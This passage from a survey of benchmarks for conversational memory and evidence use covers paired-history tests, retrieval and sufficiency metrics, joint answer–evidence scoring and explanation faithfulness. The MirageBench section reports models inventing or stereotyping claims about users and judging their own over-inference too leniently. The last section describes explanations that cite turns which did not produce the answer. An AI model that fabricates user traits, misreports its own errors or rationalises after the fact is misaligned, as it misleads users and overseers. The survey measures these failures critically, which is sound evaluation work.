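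*Same Words, Different Actions* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) built such pairs for Chinese speech systems, which have to decide whether to stop talking when the user speaks over them. In one example, the user says "Oh right, gotta buy soy sauce." If the assistant is listing groceries and has mentioned soy sauce, this is a passing comment and the assistant should carry on. If the user has just declined to buy anything more and the assistant is offering ribs, the user is adding to the order and the assistant should stop. The table shows the results for interruptions and passing comments, including 100 pairs that contrast them.

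| System | Stopped for interruptions | Kept talking through comments | Both right in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy Turn | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0% |
| SoulX-Duplug | 91.3% | 6.6% | 4% |
| Lychee-FD | 55.2% | 12.0% | 4% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 63.4% | 65.6% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (text only) | 90.7% | 86.3% | 79% |

A test with interruptions alone would have made Easy Turn look nearly perfect. Guessing by coin toss would pass 25% of the pairs, so scores of 0% and 4% suggest that those systems respond almost the same way regardless of the history. Easy Turn can't use the history because it receives only the user's remark, so it serves as a no-history baseline. The other systems also receive different amounts of context, so the table isn't a fair ranking. The recordings emphasize the start of each interruption but not of the comments, and a speech system could use that difference to tell them apart.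 Gemini worked from text, so it didn't have this cue.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests remembered preferences with 1,227 pairs of situations. In one pair, a user with a stored preference for single-origin pour-over coffee asks what to buy at a market stall. Earlier in the conversation, the user has plenty of credit in one situation and only enough for the self-serve urn in the other. The model chooses from the same four replies in both. To remove pairs whose replies gave away the answer, Lu and colleagues had a model choose three times without seeing the preference or the situation. They dropped the pair if the model picked the preference-following reply more than once.

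Seven of the eight models Lu and colleagues tested judged between 54.1% and 66.4% of pairs correctly, with Claude Opus 5 scoring highest. Grok 4.6 got 23.6%, no better than tossing a coin to decide whether to follow the preference. Five of the models were also tested without the situation. For these, the difference between the paired cases in how often the models followed the preference fell from more than 50 points to almost nothing, as it should. When the models wrote their own replies, both were appropriate in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, mostly because the models applied the preference both times. The judgments and replies were scored under different rules, so the size of the drop from one to the other is uncertain.

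Passing a pair shows that the changed event affected the answer, but not that the model used the rest of the gold evidence. A model that looked only at turn 5.4 would pass Mira's pair without having read about the original broken promise. A model might also pass by reacting to any change, so a good test needs some pairs where the answer should stay the same, for example when the change is a better chemistry mark in turn 6.2. Zhao and colleagues included 100 pairs in which the system should keep talking both times, and MiniCPM-o did so in 49% of them.

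Rewriting a history can also change its tone or length by accident. The twin dialogues in *Lost with a Map* (2026) avoid this by being identical up to the last instruction, which either confirms or cancels an earlier change of mind. This gives tight control, but the dialogues are rigid templates and differ in the final message rather than in a past event. *MemTrace* (2026) goes beyond pairs and asks repeatedly about one fact while the evidence for it is present, missing or contradicted. None of these benchmarks flips the emotional reading of a message by editing one event in an earlier session, as Mira's pair does.

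### LoCoMo-Plus: removing the shared words

Word matching works on most recall questions, but in Mira's case it would lead to her cheerful turn 3.6 and the wrong label. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed *Locomo-Plus* to remove this shortcut. Each item pairs a cue, a short exchange that reveals something lasting about a speaker, with a trigger, a remark the same speaker makes weeks or months later. In one cue, a speaker has given up sugary drinks since a cousin's diabetes diagnosis. In the trigger, the speaker barely recognizes their former self, who used to grab "whatever sounded good."

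Language models wrote the cues, covering causes, states, goals and values, and people kept those worth remembering. A model then wrote five triggers per cue, following instructions to avoid the cue's nouns and verbs. Li and colleagues discarded pairs whose cue and trigger scored as highly similar under BM25 or MPNet, an embedding model. Annotators confirmed that a helpful reply to each remaining trigger needed the cue, and the pairs were inserted into existing LoCoMo conversations. A model judge marks a reply correct if it acknowledges the cue or adapts to it, and wrong if it is generic.

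All 17 configurations did poorly, scoring between 9.6% and 26.1%. The table shows a selection.

| System | LoCoMo | LoCoMo-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole conversation | 71.8 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 63.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o with A-Mem | 59.6 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o with Mem0 | 57.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o with SeCom | 57.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o with embedding search (best of three) | 45.3 | 15.6 |
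| Qwen2.5-7B, whole conversation | 45.3 | 9.6 |

GPT-4o kept about a third of its LoCoMo score both with embedding search (33–37%) and with the whole conversation (33%), where it didn't have to search. The missing word overlap should hurt embedding search most, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in noticing that an old remark matters, or in the scoring. The triggers are often plain statements, and a sensible person might answer some of them without mentioning the past. Li and colleagues define a correct reply as any that is consistent with the cue, but their judge's instructions are stricter. Suppose a student who wanted no distractions before an exam later asks about starting a new TV series. "Maybe wait until you have more time" fits the cue, but the judge could mark it as generic.

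This strictness helps exclude lucky replies, which matters because the main results include no baseline where models reply without the history. Scores on these items also fell quickly as the conversations grew longer, which suggests that successful replies depended on the cue. But a model might still find the cue just because it stands out, since each cue is a self-contained exchange with a distinctive detail, inserted into a conversation written separately. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

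### PRAGMA: measuring how implicit a query is

*PRAGMA* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each request reveals about its answer. The benchmark has 100 synthetic users, each with about 160,000 tokens of history and four requests for advice. One request builds on past events, and another rests on a mistaken memory of them. The other two concern how the user's priorities change over a year. In one, the user asks for advice that fits the changes, and in the other, the user proposes a decision that conflicts with them.

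Retrieval implicitness is high when a query shares few words and little meaning with its supporting evidence. Instructional implicitness is high when the query doesn't signal what kind of reasoning it needs, such as correcting a false assumption. GPT-5-mini rates instructional implicitness, and Yu and colleagues combine the two measures into an overall score. In the table, "alignment" is the percentage of GPT-5-mini's replies that the judge found to fit the user's history.

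| Request | Retrieval implicitness | Instructional implicitness | Alignment, no history | Alignment, search and memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds on past events | 0.66 | 0.41 | 41 | 89–98 |
| Mistaken memory of events | 0.61 | 0.77 | 2 | 2–8 |
| Fits changed priorities | 0.67 | 0.35 | 4 | 50–81 |
| Conflicts with changed priorities | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0 | 22–42 |

The systems were three kinds of search (embedding, BM25, and one that adds neighboring turns) and three memory products (A-MEM, Mem0 and SimpleMem). Retrieval was somewhat worse for queries with higher retrieval implicitness, with rank correlations of −0.23 and −0.20 for the two reply-writing models. Higher overall implicitness was associated with lower alignment, with correlations of −0.39 and −0.31.

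Retrieval implicitness barely differs between the four types, so it can't explain their very different scores. Instructional implicitness is a better candidate. When Yu and colleagues added a warning that the user's assumption might be wrong, alignment on mistaken-memory requests rose from 3–4% to 76% with embedding search over sessions. The search was the same, so the model had failed mostly because nothing prompted it to check. The correlation with alignment may therefore mainly reflect a tendency not to contradict users, which is common to both kinds of corrective request.

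When a request builds on past events, generic advice given without the user's history still fits that history 41% of the time. Yu and colleagues call no-history alignment very low, but that is true only of the other three request types. With the full history, GPT-5-mini scored 67% on requests that build on past events, which is only 44% of the possible improvement over 41%. A second score, grounding, checks whether the reply explicitly uses the evidence, and without history it was 0% on these requests. Grounding rules out lucky guesses almost by definition, because a model can't cite events it hasn't seen. But a reply that used the history without mentioning it would also fail.

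Even when given the gold evidence, GPT-5-mini reached only 78% alignment and 17% grounding on requests that fit changed priorities if the evidence came as the original sessions. With short summaries of those sessions, it reached 99% and 86%. The judge grades replies against the same summaries, which may inflate the scores with summaries.

### VoiceLongMemEval: probing for shortcuts

In *VoiceLongMemEval* (Pahwa, Priye and Beedu, 2026), the evidence is in how the user spoke. For example, a user might say in a flat voice that a restaurant was okay, and later ask the assistant how they had felt about it. The benchmark has 316 questions, and the main comparison gives models the conversation either as a bare transcript or with written descriptions of the delivery, such as "quick and light, laughs mid-sentence." The bare transcript works like a no-history baseline, but it removes only the delivery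 and keeps the words.

To prevent models from answering from the words alone, Pahwa and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B answer the questions from the transcript, then revised or discarded those it got right. They also checked for answers that matched the usual reaction to an event, so that good news would not necessarily sound happy. Eight other models then scored 6.2% to 14.5% with transcripts alone and 19.5% to 56.1% with descriptions added. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, rising from 14.5% to 56.1%. The transcript scores may still overstate how much models can infer from the words, because the set includes 27 questions about episodes that never happened, and a model that always replied that the history doesn't contain the answer would score 8.5%.

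The filter works only for the model and prompt used to create it. The indirect questions don't mention the user's voice or manner. On an early version of them, Opus scored 16.9% from bare transcripts, and 55.7% when given a hint to consider how things were said. Adding descriptions then raised its score by only 7.4 points more. Since the transcript contains no sound, the model must have inferred the delivery from the words. Its accuracy fell to 4.3% when Pahwa and colleagues scrambled the evidence sessions, so its answers depended on the conversation.

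Adding real descriptions to the transcript raised scores by about 42 points for Opus and 38 for GPT-5.5. In the same runs, adding random emotion labels raised them by 5.7 and 4.5 points, so perhaps an eighth of the gain doesn't depend on the descriptions being right.

Pahwa and colleagues also tested whether ranking sessions by the density of their emotional annotations could find the relevant session in the full histories of about 100,000 tokens. This crude rule put the right session first in 13.1% of cases, compared with 3.3% for a random choice. They accepted this result because it was below the 15% limit they had set.

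The structure of the histories explains most of this result. A question with one relevant session also has 40 neutral sessions and six emotional distractors, so a rule that could only tell emotional sessions from neutral ones would be right one time in seven, or 14%. The probe apparently did little better than that, which is reassuring, but a model could still use emotion to discard most of the history.

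A second probe, based on session length, never found the right session. A random choice would have succeeded 3.3% of the time, so this failure doesn't show that length is uninformative. If the probe put the longest sessions first, the relevant session was never the longest, and a model could use that to narrow the search. Neither probe helps much in interpreting the published scores, though, because the models in the main comparison saw only the relevant sessions and five unrelated ones.

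## Retrieval: measuring whether the right evidence was found

A model can pass the test on Mira's pair of histories without reading about the practice sheet, so a retrieval task checks more directly what the model found. Researchers apply the same measures to two lists of turns, the ones a search system passes to the reader and the ones the reader names as its evidence. The reader can ignore turn 2.4 even when the search system delivers it, so interpreting a score requires knowing which list it describes.

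### Scoring a list of turns

Suppose the gold evidence is turns 12, 87 and 140, and a system returns turns 87, 140, 141 and 200. Two of the four returned turns are gold, so precision is 0.50. The system found two of the three gold turns, so recall is 0.67. F1, calculated as for A-MBER, is 0.57. The system gets no credit for turn 141, although that turn directly follows a gold turn and may be the reply to it.

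Two other measures give only 0 or 1 per question. If G is the gold evidence, E the returned set and E_k its first k turns, then

hit@k = 1 if E_k contains at least one turn of G, and 0 otherwise;

complete evidence recall = 1 if E contains every turn of G, and 0 otherwise.

The example has a hit@4 of 1 and a complete evidence recall of 0. Unlike A-MBER's set match, complete evidence recall doesn't penalize extra turns. A system that returned the whole history would always score 1, so the measure is useful only with a limit on how much the system may return.

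Hits by pure luck are rare if the units are single turns. The chance that five random turns out of 500 include at least one of three gold turns is

1 − C(497, 5) / C(500, 5) ≈ 0.03,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The chance that they include all three is about one in two million. Larger units make luck much more common. If the 500 turns are split into 25 sessions of 20, and the gold turns are in three different sessions, five random sessions will include a gold one about half the time. A hit rate for sessions therefore can't be compared with a hit rate for turns.

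The averaging method can also change the recall score a lot. Suppose a system finds the only gold turn for one question and none of the nine gold turns for another. Averaging the two questions' recalls gives 0.50, but pooling their turns gives 0.10. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* pools turns for recall, so questions with more gold turns count for more, but it weights questions equally when counting how often the complete set was found.

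### Relevant turns and sufficient sets

One question in LongMemEval-S is how many days a remote shutter release took to arrive. The user ordered it on 5 February and received it on 10 February, and mentioned the two events in different sessions. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*, a similarity search returned the order along with other memories about photography, but ranked the arrival too low to include it. The system then gave an answer about selling an old tripod. The search counts as a hit because it found one of the two turns labelled as evidence, but what it returned isn't enough to work out the delivery time.

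Relevance is a property of one turn. A person can judge it by looking at that turn and the question. Sufficiency is a property of a set, since the two dates give the answer together and neither gives it alone. For a question q with reference answer y* and a set of turns E, the formal definition is

S(q, E) = 1 if a reader can determine y* from q and the text of E, and 0 otherwise.

Similarity search scores each turn separately, so the turn about the arrival does not score higher for supplying what the turn about the order lacks. The search may fill its list with several turns that repeat the order date.

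The distinction between relevance and sufficiency comes from legal scholarship on evidence, in particular a 2023 article by Michael Pardo. An exhibit is relevant if it bears on a fact that matters to the case. The evidence as a whole is sufficient if a reasonable judge or jury could reach the finding from it. The judge or jury considers whether the exhibits together support one explanation better than its rivals, rather than scoring each exhibit and adding up the scores. Mira's complaint about pity in turn 4.7 is relevant to how she takes an offer of help, but on its own it would also fit a confident student who finds sympathy annoying. The broken promise in 2.4 and the failed repair in 5.4 make withdrawal the better explanation.

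The legal standard is weaker than the formula's, which requires evidence that settles the answer. A court needs only evidence that could support the finding, even if another reasonable jury might have decided differently. The formula's standard is fair for a question about a delivery time, but the legal standard suits Mira's case better because her three turns make withdrawal the best interpretation without ruling out all others.

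Two language models judged sufficiency from the question, the reference answer and the retrieved text, with the identity of the retrieval system hidden, and a third model settled disagreements. The table gives results on LongMemEval-S, with all systems searching the same stored turns. BFR, the paper's own method, lists what the question requires (here, an order date and an arrival date), selects a few turns that cover the list, and then keeps searching for new turns until it has used up a fixed budget.

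| System | Found a marked answer turn | Had a sufficient set | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 (simplified) | 64.8% | 48% | 72.4% |
| A-Mem (simplified) | 82.2% | 38% | 68.6% |
| MRAgent (simplified) | 78.8% | 56% | 71.4% |
| BFR, selection only | 85.0% | 48% | 70.4% |
| BFR with further search | 91.4% | 65% | 82.2% |

A-Mem finds a marked turn far more often than Mem0 does, but it retrieves a sufficient set of turns less often and gives fewer correct answers. The simplified Mem0 is a word search over the turns, and the simplified A-Mem is an embedding search without the real system's linked notes. The rows therefore compare search methods rather than products. BFR's largest gain comes from the further search, as sufficiency is 48% with its selection step alone.

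Part of that gain comes from returning more text. On LoCoMo, a text-only version of BFR gave the reader 34 turns on average, compared with 10 for selection alone. The full version of MRAgent, which searches a graph of linked memories, found gold evidence for 88.9% of 81 questions while returning an average of 2.4 items, compared with 77.8% for the text-only BFR on the same questions. Precision would reflect this difference in length, but hits and sufficiency don't.

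The sufficiency figures are also less certain than the hit rates. No person checked the labels, and the models that assigned them were given the reference answer, which can make thin evidence look adequate. All seven sufficiency figures for LongMemEval-S are whole percentages, which would be unlikely with 500 questions and suggests a sample of about 100. With a sample that small, each figure has a margin of error of nearly ±10 points, and the gap between Mem0 and A-Mem could be largely due to chance. Mem0 also had more sufficient sets than A-Mem on LoCoMo (45.5% to 36.5% on 200 questions), but its hit rate was also higher there.

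### Where supporting turns get lost

A system can find a supporting turn and still drop it before it reaches the reader model. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* tracks these supporting ("gold") turns through each stage of a typical pipeline. Word search and embedding search retrieve candidate turns, a small model scores each one separately against the question, and the ten highest-scoring turns go to the reader model. The test data are 108 questions from REALTALK, a set of ten real conversations between people held over 21 days. Each question needs several supporting turns (327 in total), most of which share no content word with the question.

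The paper compares this pipeline with its own method, EviCover. EviCover first has a language model turn the question into up to four things that could be observed in a conversation. For a question about whether someone behaves irresponsibly, these might be behavior that affected other people and an unfulfilled obligation. EviCover searches for each one separately, then chooses the final ten turns as a set, replacing a turn only when the new one adds something the others lack.

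| Stage | Ordinary pipeline: gold turns kept (of 327) | Ordinary pipeline: complete sets (of 108) | EviCover: gold turns kept | EviCover: complete sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All turns found | not reported | not reported | 217 | 63 |
| Best 120 candidates | not reported | not reported | 207 | 60 |
| Best 60 candidates | 172 | 50 | 188 | 55 |
| Ten turns for the reader | 114 | 36 | 124 | 38 |

With EviCover, the search did not find the complete set of evidence for 45 of the 108 questions. Scoring lost another three sets and the final selection lost 22, so 38 reached the reader. The selection losses were avoidable, since an ideal choice of ten turns from the same candidates would have kept all 60 remaining sets. A model that scores turns one at a time tends to choose several that support the same point, as the shutter-release case illustrates.

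EviCover clearly improves results at the candidate stage, but the final results improve little. The reader gets two more complete sets than before, which could be chance, and only about one in nine of the turns it receives is gold. Judged answers barely changed. The method also makes about 17 extra language model calls per question and more than doubles the search time.

Finding the turns is therefore the larger problem. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) propose a different remedy in *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory*. They observe that messages about one event tend to come close together in time, so a message that matches the question can lead to related messages that don't match it. Their system, T-Mem, looks for clusters of matches and searches the surrounding hours. On group chats of 30,000 messages, it recovered 72.8% of the key evidence within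 36 messages, compared with 56.6% for the word search it starts from. This method would help less with Mira, whose supporting turns are spread over three sessions.

Some missing turns do more damage than others. Guo and colleagues added messages that change a decision, then a final message that restores the original. If a search returns a change without the message cancelling it, the reader gets relevant, genuine evidence for the wrong answer. The researchers therefore report how often this happens and how often the search returns the whole chain. Recall alone would count a missing change and a missing cancellation equally. Even with T-Mem, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 38.3% as the average chain grew from two to three added messages.

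### Choosing the right session when all are in view

A model can also pick the wrong evidence when the whole history is in its context. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) gives models eight earlier sessions, only about 8,000 tokens in total, followed by a new request. In its 756 histories, users' preferences depend on the circumstances. One researcher, for example, wants a paper to focus on classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen, and to embrace computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. The user never states the preference in the new request, so the model has to recognize which earlier sessions share the request's circumstances and infer the preference from the user's feedback in them.

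A model judge broke the true and the inferred preference into short checklists. Precision is the share of inferred items that match the true preference, and recall is the share of true items that the model inferred, with half credit for partial matches. None of the ten models exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 49.1% and 64.6%. The task didn't ask models to name the relevant sessions, so these scores don't measure whether they could.

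The evidence about finding the right session is indirect but fairly strong. When Kim and colleagues supplied only the relevant sessions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's precision rose to 69.6% and its recall to 84.5%, and the F1 scores of all ten models rose by roughly 20 to 30 points. They also read 50 low-scoring answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 had used a preference from the wrong circumstances in 86% of its 50 answers. Llama 3.1 405B did so in 40% of its answers, and in another 50% it hardly used the history and inferred something obvious from the request. Session summaries raised recall more than precision, which suggests that they help a model extract preferences but not choose among them.

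Most models did better on histories in which the user's preference had changed, although Kim and colleagues had expected these histories to be harder. The relevant sessions in them tend to come last, and the models favored recent sessions. A benchmark whose gold evidence is usually recent would therefore raise the scores of models that favor recent sessions regardless of relevance. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

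### Right answers and right evidence

A benchmark that scores both the answer and the evidence can sort each item into one of four cells. For Mira, they look like this:

| | Right evidence | Wrong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | "Withdrawn", naming turns 2.4, 4.7 and 5.4 | "Withdrawn", naming the chemistry mark in 6.2 |
| **Wrong answer** | "Confident", naming turns 2.4, 4.7 and 5.4 | "Confident", naming the cheerful remark in 3.6 |

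Joint scoring gives credit only for the top-left cell. As with A-MBER's scores, two separate averages can't replace it. If a is the share of right answers and e the share with right evidence, the joint share j can lie anywhere in the range

max(0, a + e − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(a, e).

If a model answers 70% of items correctly and retrieves the right evidence for 60%, the share of items with both right, j, is between 30% and 60%. The share with a right answer but the wrong evidence is 40% when j is 30%, and falls to 10% when j is 60%. If getting the answer right were independent of finding the right evidence, j would be 42%.

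When a is larger than e, the averages give a minimum of a − e for the share of questions answered correctly without sufficient evidence. The simplified A-Mem answered 68.6% of LongMemEval-S questions correctly but retrieved sufficient evidence for only 38%. If both figures describe the same questions, it answered at least 30.6% of the questions correctly without sufficient evidence. A-Mem is unlikely to have guessed so many personal facts. A lenient answer judge and strict sufficiency labels probably explain part of the gap, since the judge was instructed to accept any answer on the same topic as the reference.

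Few papers report all four cells, but *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to reconstruct them for Nemori, a memory system that stores conversations as summarized episodes. The counts below cover 1,531 LoCoMo questions, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the answers.

| | Retrieved episodes cover all gold turns | They cover some or none |
|---|---|---|
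| **Right answer** | 953 (62%) | 217 (14%) |
| **Wrong answer** | 101 (7%) | 260 (17%) |

Accuracy was 90.4% with complete coverage, 59.9% with partial coverage and 36.6% with none. Nearly one in five correct answers came without complete coverage. Some of these may still have had support, because Nemori also extracts separate facts from the conversation, which the coverage measure ignores. The measure can also overstate support, because it counts a gold turn as covered if it belongs to a retrieved episode, even if the reader sees only a summary of it.

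*ETAMem* (2026) reports a similar breakdown for LongMemEval-S, in which right answers without complete evidence are rarer. They appear in only two of the six question types, at 1.8% and 6.0%, whereas wrong answers despite successful retrieval make up 14.8% of all questions.

Joint scoring of dialogue predates these memory systems. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECODE, a test in which a model decides whether the last line of a conversation contradicts anything said earlier. People wrote lines that contradicted the conversation and marked the earlier lines involved. Three more people had to confirm each contradiction in the test set. One detector, based on the language model RoBERTa, compares the last line with each earlier line by the same speaker. It reports a contradiction if any pair scores above a threshold, and gives the lines in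 those pairs as evidence.

This detector labeled 93.2% of conversations correctly. When Nie and colleagues also required the evidence to match exactly, the score fell to 80.9%, so about one conversation in eight had the right label but evidence that didn't match exactly. Even a single extra line counts as a failure under this rule. A more lenient joint score could multiply the label score by the evidence F1, which would give 0.57 for a right label with the four turns in the earlier example.

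Joint scores need a baseline as much as judgment scores do. Half the conversations contain no contradiction, so their correct evidence is an empty set. A detector that always reports "no contradiction" gets 50% on both the labels and the joint score. One version of the detector, trained on general text rather than dialogue, got 77.4% of the labels right but had a joint score of 47.7%, below that baseline.

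Nie and colleagues also tested models that don't name any evidence. They deleted the contradicted lines, so that the last line no longer contradicted anything. A model that read the whole conversation at once had scored 96.9% on the ordinary test, higher than the pairwise detector. After the deletion, it still reported a contradiction about two times in three, while the pairwise detector was right 78.4% of the time. The whole-conversation model must have been relying largely on something else, perhaps the way people write when asked to contradict themselves. The same test would work for Mira. If a model still answers "withdrawn" after turns 2.4, 4.7 and 5.4 are gone, those turns weren't the reason for its answer.

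*MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for right answers that rest on a wrong record of the past. For example, if a user corrects a ZIP code and the system keeps both codes as current, it may give the right one when asked and still put the old one on a form the next day. *MemOps* has 2,006 questions about conversations in which users state, correct and retract information, or reveal a preference indirectly. A model judge grades the answers and checks whether they rest on the user statements that the question requires, which Hao and colleagues call provenance support.

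Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.914 on accuracy and 0.944 on provenance support when the relevant conversation came directly before the question. In histories of about 61,000 tokens, its accuracy fell to 0.790 and its provenance support to 0.584. GPT-4o had almost the same accuracy in the long histories, 0.794, but scored 0.823 on provenance support. Hao and colleagues don't report a joint score. If both averages cover the same questions, though, the gap between Qwen's two scores implies that at least 21% of its answers in the long histories were right without the required support.

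Models also had trouble with the order of events. In the long histories, GPT-4o almost always picked the right value from a list of candidates (0.984), but it scored only 0.390 on reconstructing how the information had changed over time, down from 0.866 when the evidence was close by. A model can evidently choose the current value without correctly reconstructing how it came about. The differences between models are less certain than these large drops because a single judge, GPT-4o, assigned the grades, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge some instability in the judging.

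### When several sets support one answer

All the measures that use gold evidence depend on the annotators having found the right turns, but people often repeat themselves. Suppose that Mira had asked the tutor again, in turn 6.5, to stop feeling sorry for her. Turns 2.4, 5.4 and 6.5 would then support withdrawal just as strongly as the original gold set of 2.4, 4.7 and 5.4. But a model that named them would get an F1 of 0.67 and a complete evidence recall of 0, and joint scoring with a strict match would count its correct answer as a failure.

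*Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* shows signs of this. On 33 LoCoMo questions that need several turns, BFR returned all the gold evidence for four, but the judges found its evidence sufficient for ten, so for at least six questions other turns seem to have supplied the missing evidence. Conversely, on 50 questions about time, BFR returned all the gold evidence for 41 but a sufficient set for only 37, so in at least four cases the gold turns didn't seem to be enough. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* acknowledges that its counts are based on the published annotations, not on every valid proof.

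If annotators can list the alternatives in advance, G₁ to G_m, a benchmark can score the returned set against each one and keep the best result:

score(E) = max over j of F1(E, G_j).

The list grows quickly when each part of the case has its own substitutes. Two possible turns for each of three parts make eight sets. It is easier to mark the parts and accept any suitable turn for each. Mira's case needs a failure of help, an objection to the tutor's manner and a failed repair, and either 4.7 or 6.5 would do for the objection. Guo and colleagues score their searches similarly. They count a piece of evidence as found if the search returns either the main message or an equivalent one that has passed an audit. Such an audit should cover the output of every system in the comparison. Otherwise, the systems examined most closely get credit that the others would also have earned.

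Judging sufficiency directly requires no list, but the judge then has to distinguish evidence that supports an answer from evidence that is merely consistent with it. This is hardest for questions like Mira's. A judge who knows that the answer is "withdrawn" might accept the chemistry mark in turn 6.2, since a poor mark can discourage anyone. It would be a stricter test to show the judge only the evidence and the four labels, without the reference answer. When a student says she will do her lab report herself, the chemistry mark gives little reason to choose "withdrawn" over "confident".

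## Explanation: whether the stated reasons are supported and were really used

A single score for an explanation can blur three questions:

1. Do the cited turns exist, and do they contain what the model attributes to them?
2. Do they support the interpretation?
3. Did they produce the answer?

An explanation is supported if the answers to the first two questions are yes. It is faithful only if the answer to the third is also yes. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a faithful citation in much the same way. The source must be in the model's input, support the statement and causally affect it.

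Suppose a model labels nearly every polite refusal "withdrawn", whatever came before. It picks that label for Mira from the wording of "It's fine, I'll do it myself." When asked to explain, it searches the history for turns that fit and writes explanation A:

> Mira is withdrawing. The tutor promised a practice sheet and never produced it (2.4). She asked it to stop pitying her (4.7), but it pitied her again when it apologized (5.4). She no longer expects its offers to help, and a polite refusal is the easiest way to end them.

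The three turns exist, contain what the model attributes to them, and support its reading, but the model would have chosen the same label without them. A second model that worked out the label from those turns could write the same explanation word for word, so a reader couldn't tell the two models apart from their explanations. Mira's paired histories would distinguish them, because only the second model would change its label to "confident" in the history where the tutor helped without pity.

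### Grading an explanation step by step

The rubric below covers the first two questions, with criteria similar to those of A-MBER's model judge.

| Criterion | 1 point | ½ point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Mira is withdrawing | – | Any other reading |
| Turns | Cites a failure of help, an objection to the tutor's manner and a failed repair, all described accurately | Cites only some of these | Cites none of these, or misdescribes them |
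| Connecting step | Explains why those turns give the refusal this meaning | Hints at the link | Gives no link or a wrong one |
| Added claims | Every claim about Mira is in the history or one short step from it | – | At least one claim has no basis |

Another model writes explanation B:

> Mira is withdrawing. The tutor never produced her practice sheet (2.4), and she did badly on a chemistry quiz (6.2). Her parents probably pressured her about grades, so she is losing confidence.

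| Criterion | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 1 |
| Turns | 1 | ½ |
| Connecting step | 1 | 0 |
| Added claims | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 1½ |

Both turns cited in explanation B appear in the history, but the explanation leaves out the objection and the failed repair. It attributes the refusal to Mira's grades instead of the tutor's offers, so it loses the point for the connecting step. It also loses the last point because it refers to her parents, whom the history never mentions.

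The answer "Mira is withdrawing", with no explanation, would score 2, more than explanation B, because it makes no further claims that could be unsupported. Benchmarks should therefore report the four marks separately. Explanation A gets full marks whether or not the model used the turns it cites.

### Claims about the user that the history does not support

Claims like the one about Mira's parents are common when models write about a user. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured them in *The Personalization Mirage* using the MirageBench benchmark. It sorts each claim into one of four classes, shown here with examples about Mira.

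| Class | Basis for the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The user said it | She asked the tutor to stop pitying her |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step from what the user said | She found the apology annoying |
| Stereotype | What people in the user's group are supposedly like | As a physics student, she prefers to work alone |
| Fabricated | None | Her parents put pressure on her about grades |

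Each of 150 invented users revealed three facts, such as a job, a hobby and something the cat did that morning. Twelve models completed six tasks for each user, including choosing a birthday gift and describing the user's home. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims from the responses and classified them. The over-inference rate is the share of claims classified as stereotyped or fabricated.

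Every model over-inferred, at rates between 35% and 49%. The rate was 27% for the gift task and 58% for the home task. The tasks are partly responsible, since a user who reveals three facts and then asks for a description of their home is asking for a guess. When Sun and colleagues asked the models just to list what they could infer, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. An explanation task is closer to listing inferences than to writing a dating profile, another of the six tasks, so explanations may contain fewer unsupported claims than the main results suggest.

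Each model also classified the claims in its own responses. Models with lower self-reported rates of over-inference tended to have higher measured rates (rank correlation −0.60). Qwen3-8B had the lowest self-reported rate, 13.0%, and the highest measured rate, 48.7%. Kimi-K2.5 had a self-reported rate of 58.2% and a measured rate of 43.1%. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models are more lenient and classify nearly all their own inferences as reasonable.

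This finding is tentative. With only 12 models, the correlation's 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. Two weaker models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, account for much of the pattern, and without them the correlation is about −0.33. Within one model, the self-audit still helped somewhat to identify the responses with the most over-inference. A developer could use it to filter one model's claims, but comparing models by their self-reported rates could lead to choosing the wrong one.

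MirageBench's main test uses three facts per user rather than a dialogue history, but a small pilot with two users ran for eight rounds of conversation. Over those rounds, GPT-5.5's stored notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, which is unsurprising because the instructions encouraged models to keep old entries. In round 2 the model recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one user, and it kept this note after round 7, when the user described visiting a big city for the first time. An explanation could later cite such a note as evidence, and a grader who checked only the notes would accept it, so the grader needs to check the original turns.

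### Removing the cited turns, or keeping only them

To find out whether the cited turns produced the answer, a tester has to change the input and see what happens to the output. Let H be the history, E the cited turns and p(a | H) the probability that the model gives answer a after reading H. The removal test deletes the cited turns, much as Nie and colleagues deleted contradicted lines, and the isolation test deletes everything else:

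drop = p(a | H) − p(a | H without E)

hold = p(a | E) − p(a | H)

A large drop means the answer depended on the cited turns, and a hold near zero means those turns alone are enough to keep the model's answer. In this invented example, both models answer "withdrawn" and write explanation A.

| What the model reads, besides the anchor turn | Model that used the turns | Model that cited them afterwards |
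|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| History without 2.4, 4.7 and 5.4 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Only 2.4, 4.7 and 5.4 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| **Drop** | **0.45** | **0.02** |
| **Hold** | **−0.04** | **−0.01** |

The removal test distinguishes between the two models, but the isolation test does not. A model that answers "withdrawn" no matter what it reads passes the isolation test with any turns, so a tester also needs a baseline showing how the model answers without any history.

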